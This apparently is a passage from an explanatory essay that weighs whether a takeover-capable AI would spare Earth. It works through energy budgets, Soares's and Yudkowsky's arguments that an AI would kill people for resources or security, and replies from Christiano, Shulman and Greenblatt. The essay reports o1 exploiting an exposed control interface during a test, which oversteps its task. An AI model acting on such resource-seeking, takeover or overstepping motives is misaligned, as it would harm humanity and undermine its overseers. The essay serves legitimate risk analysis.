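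A builder with a full swarm could supply the 2.5 × 10³² joules needed to take the Earth apart, because the Sun emits that much energy in about a week. The Earth contains about half of the material in the inner planets and the Moon, so adding it to a swarm built from the rest would roughly double the swarm's material. At the Landauer limit, that would raise the computing rate by about 19 percent. If the builder had already extracted the heavy elements from the giant planets, adding the Earth would raise the rate by less than one percent. Even that gain would be millions of times larger than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. The argument that the Earth is too small to matter is therefore much weaker for its material than for its sunlight.

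Living things could also serve as fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that an AI could use the biosphere's many calories as well as the Sun's energy. Burning every living thing would release about 2 × 10²² joules, enough to supply people's present energy use for about 30 years. The biosphere would be a tempting fuel only early on, because an industry using 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would use it up in about six months, and a full swarm would collect as much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

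Soares imagined a more extreme case in a 2023 parable, which the book's supplement reprints in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. An AI burns people and the biosphere, then pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently. Taking the Sun apart would require as much energy as it now emits in tens of millions of years, so a swarm would block Earth's sunlight long before the Sun was gone.

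Soares argues that, apart from wanting resources, an AI might kill people to stop them from building another superintelligence that could threaten it. He thinks this would probably be easier than protecting all its infrastructure against such a rival. Critics reply that an AI with the resources of the Solar System could easily defeat anything people built on Earth, or prevent them from building it.

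### The price of sparing the Earth

The Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, and people need even less power than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts. Growing their food under lamps would take far more, because only about 1 percent of the electricity would end up as energy in food.

| What the AI provides | Power (W) | Share of the Sun's output |
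|---|---|---|
| The energy people's bodies use | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Food grown under lamps | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The sunlight that strikes the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| An open gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The gap would let through much more light than the Earth receives, because the Sun isn't a point. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth, the gap would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across, and most of the light that passed through it would miss the Earth. Other collectors farther out could catch this stray light, which would bring the loss back down towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

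A gap in the swarm that let sunlight through would not be enough to protect the Earth, however. The rest of the swarm would send the Earth about the same power again as infrared, so the Earth would receive about twice its usual power and overheat. The AI would have to aim the swarm's radiators away from the Earth or build a shield. A shield 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, at the point between the Earth and the Sun where spacecraft can stay most easily, would need a radius about 100 times the Earth's, because the swarm would fill a large part of the sky. The AI could build this shield with less than a ten-thousandth of the swarm's material, but it would have to protect the Earth on purpose.

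### Yudkowsky's case against relying on size

An AI wouldn't necessarily leave the Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do so. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares the Earth's share of sunlight with $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault can easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that alone doesn't lead him to do it. If the AI has no interest in people, a gap in the swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth would leave it with slightly less energy for things it does want.

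People might not be able to earn enough to buy the sunlight by working for the AI. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively better at and they trade, the first saves one hour and the second saves five. But the example assumes that both countries keep their land and that their workers stay alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work often no longer covered the cost of their hay.

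The figures used earlier for chips and brains support him. If the AI turned 22 percent of the Earth's sunlight into electricity for 2025 chips, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP per second. By Cannell's estimate of what a brain computes, that would match the brains of at least several thousand times the present human population, so people would have to offer something very unusual to be worth more to the AI than that much computing.

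Yudkowsky also has to explain why any AI would want so much energy. His simplest answer is that a company that built an AI content with one solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that training an AI on hard problems makes it persistent. For example, during a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, the program that o1 was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and started a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky compares this persistence with that of the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn without any human-like emotion.

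The o1 case is evidence that training can produce persistence within a task, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would keep seeking resources after finishing one. Yudkowsky gives two further arguments that it would. First, an AI that settles for "good enough" results might still build a successor that doesn't, because the successor would also achieve a good enough result. Second, if training gives an AI a goal with a hundred parts, the AI would try to capture all the Sun's energy even if only one part benefited from ever more energy.

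### Slight concern, trade and uncertainty

A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* agreed that superintelligences that don't care about people would not leave them sunlight. It is harder to say whether an AI would care so little. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in exchanges with Soares in 2023 that even a badly aligned AI might care slightly. People give a little weight to many things, including the wishes of weaker creatures. An AI trained on human writing might give a tiny weight to the wishes of the people already alive, which would be enough because it would give up so little by sparing them.

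Yudkowsky's own picture of a goal with a hundred parts supports this reply. If training can produce one part that makes an AI always want more energy, it might also produce one that makes the AI want people to survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever its training data mentions, and suspect that doing so is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and life in tribes. Even if an AI did spend a billionth of its resources on "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort this one, much as people who love nature might want to edit out its parasites. The AI might digitise everyone's brain to save matter, hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them.

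An AI that cared enough to give up a billionth of the Sun's output could keep the Earth alive, since that is more than twice the sunlight that strikes the planet. Leaving an open gap in a swarm near the Sun would take more than that share unless the AI caught the light that missed the Earth, so it might prefer to keep people under lamps. In several of the supplement's examples, people or their digital copies survive in a world that most of them would hate. The response is therefore a stronger argument against hoping for a good future than against hoping that somebody survives.

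An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive could still kill many of them while fighting for control, and Christiano doesn't claim that such a preference makes a takeover safe. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 percent.

Carl Shulman, who broadly agrees with Christiano, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also consider trade with someone other than the people on Earth. An AI might one day meet aliens or other AIs that would pay it for having kept its creators alive. It might also suspect that it was in a test or a simulation, whose operators would reward mercy. If it gives such a reward a probability p, and the reward is worth a share v of all its resources, sparing the Earth's sunlight is worthwhile when

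p × v > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A one-in-a-million chance of gaining a thousandth more resources would be enough.

This argument's weakness is that an AI could imagine many other buyers, some of whom might pay for different things, or even for the opposite. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault gave $77 to random projects, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are many more possible projects than that. The AI would need a reason to expect payment for people in particular. An AI that wanted to make a sale later could also store scans of people's brains and let the Earth die.

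Greenblatt also considers the early period more dangerous than the later loss of sunlight. An AI might kill people to take control, or let its first factories ruin the climate because slowing down would be risky.

### What each side must assume about an AI's motives

The Earth would lose its sunlight only if at least one powerful AI had a goal that more energy always helps, and no stronger AI or government stopped it. That AI would also have to give people's survival less weight than the little it would give up to protect them, or want something for them that doesn't include a living Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods make all of this likely.

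An AI would spare the Earth only if, at every stage, it had a motive that outweighed what it would lose by doing so. It might care about people a little, expect someone to reward it, or obey people who want a habitable planet. Christiano, Shulman and Greenblatt think such motives are plausible enough that people would have a real chance of surviving an AI takeover. Nobody can yet measure whether training produces a concern for people as weak as one part in a billion, or whether that concern would last as the AI changed itself.

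A preference for building in space wouldn't by itself protect people on Earth. An AI that put its computers in a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun for purely thermal reasons would darken the Earth without building anything on it. To protect people, the AI would have to consider them when designing the swarm, including when choosing the tilt of its orbits, the direction of its waste heat and the planets it used for material. Before that, it would have to care about people enough to limit industry on the ground, even when stopping early could let a rival overtake it.
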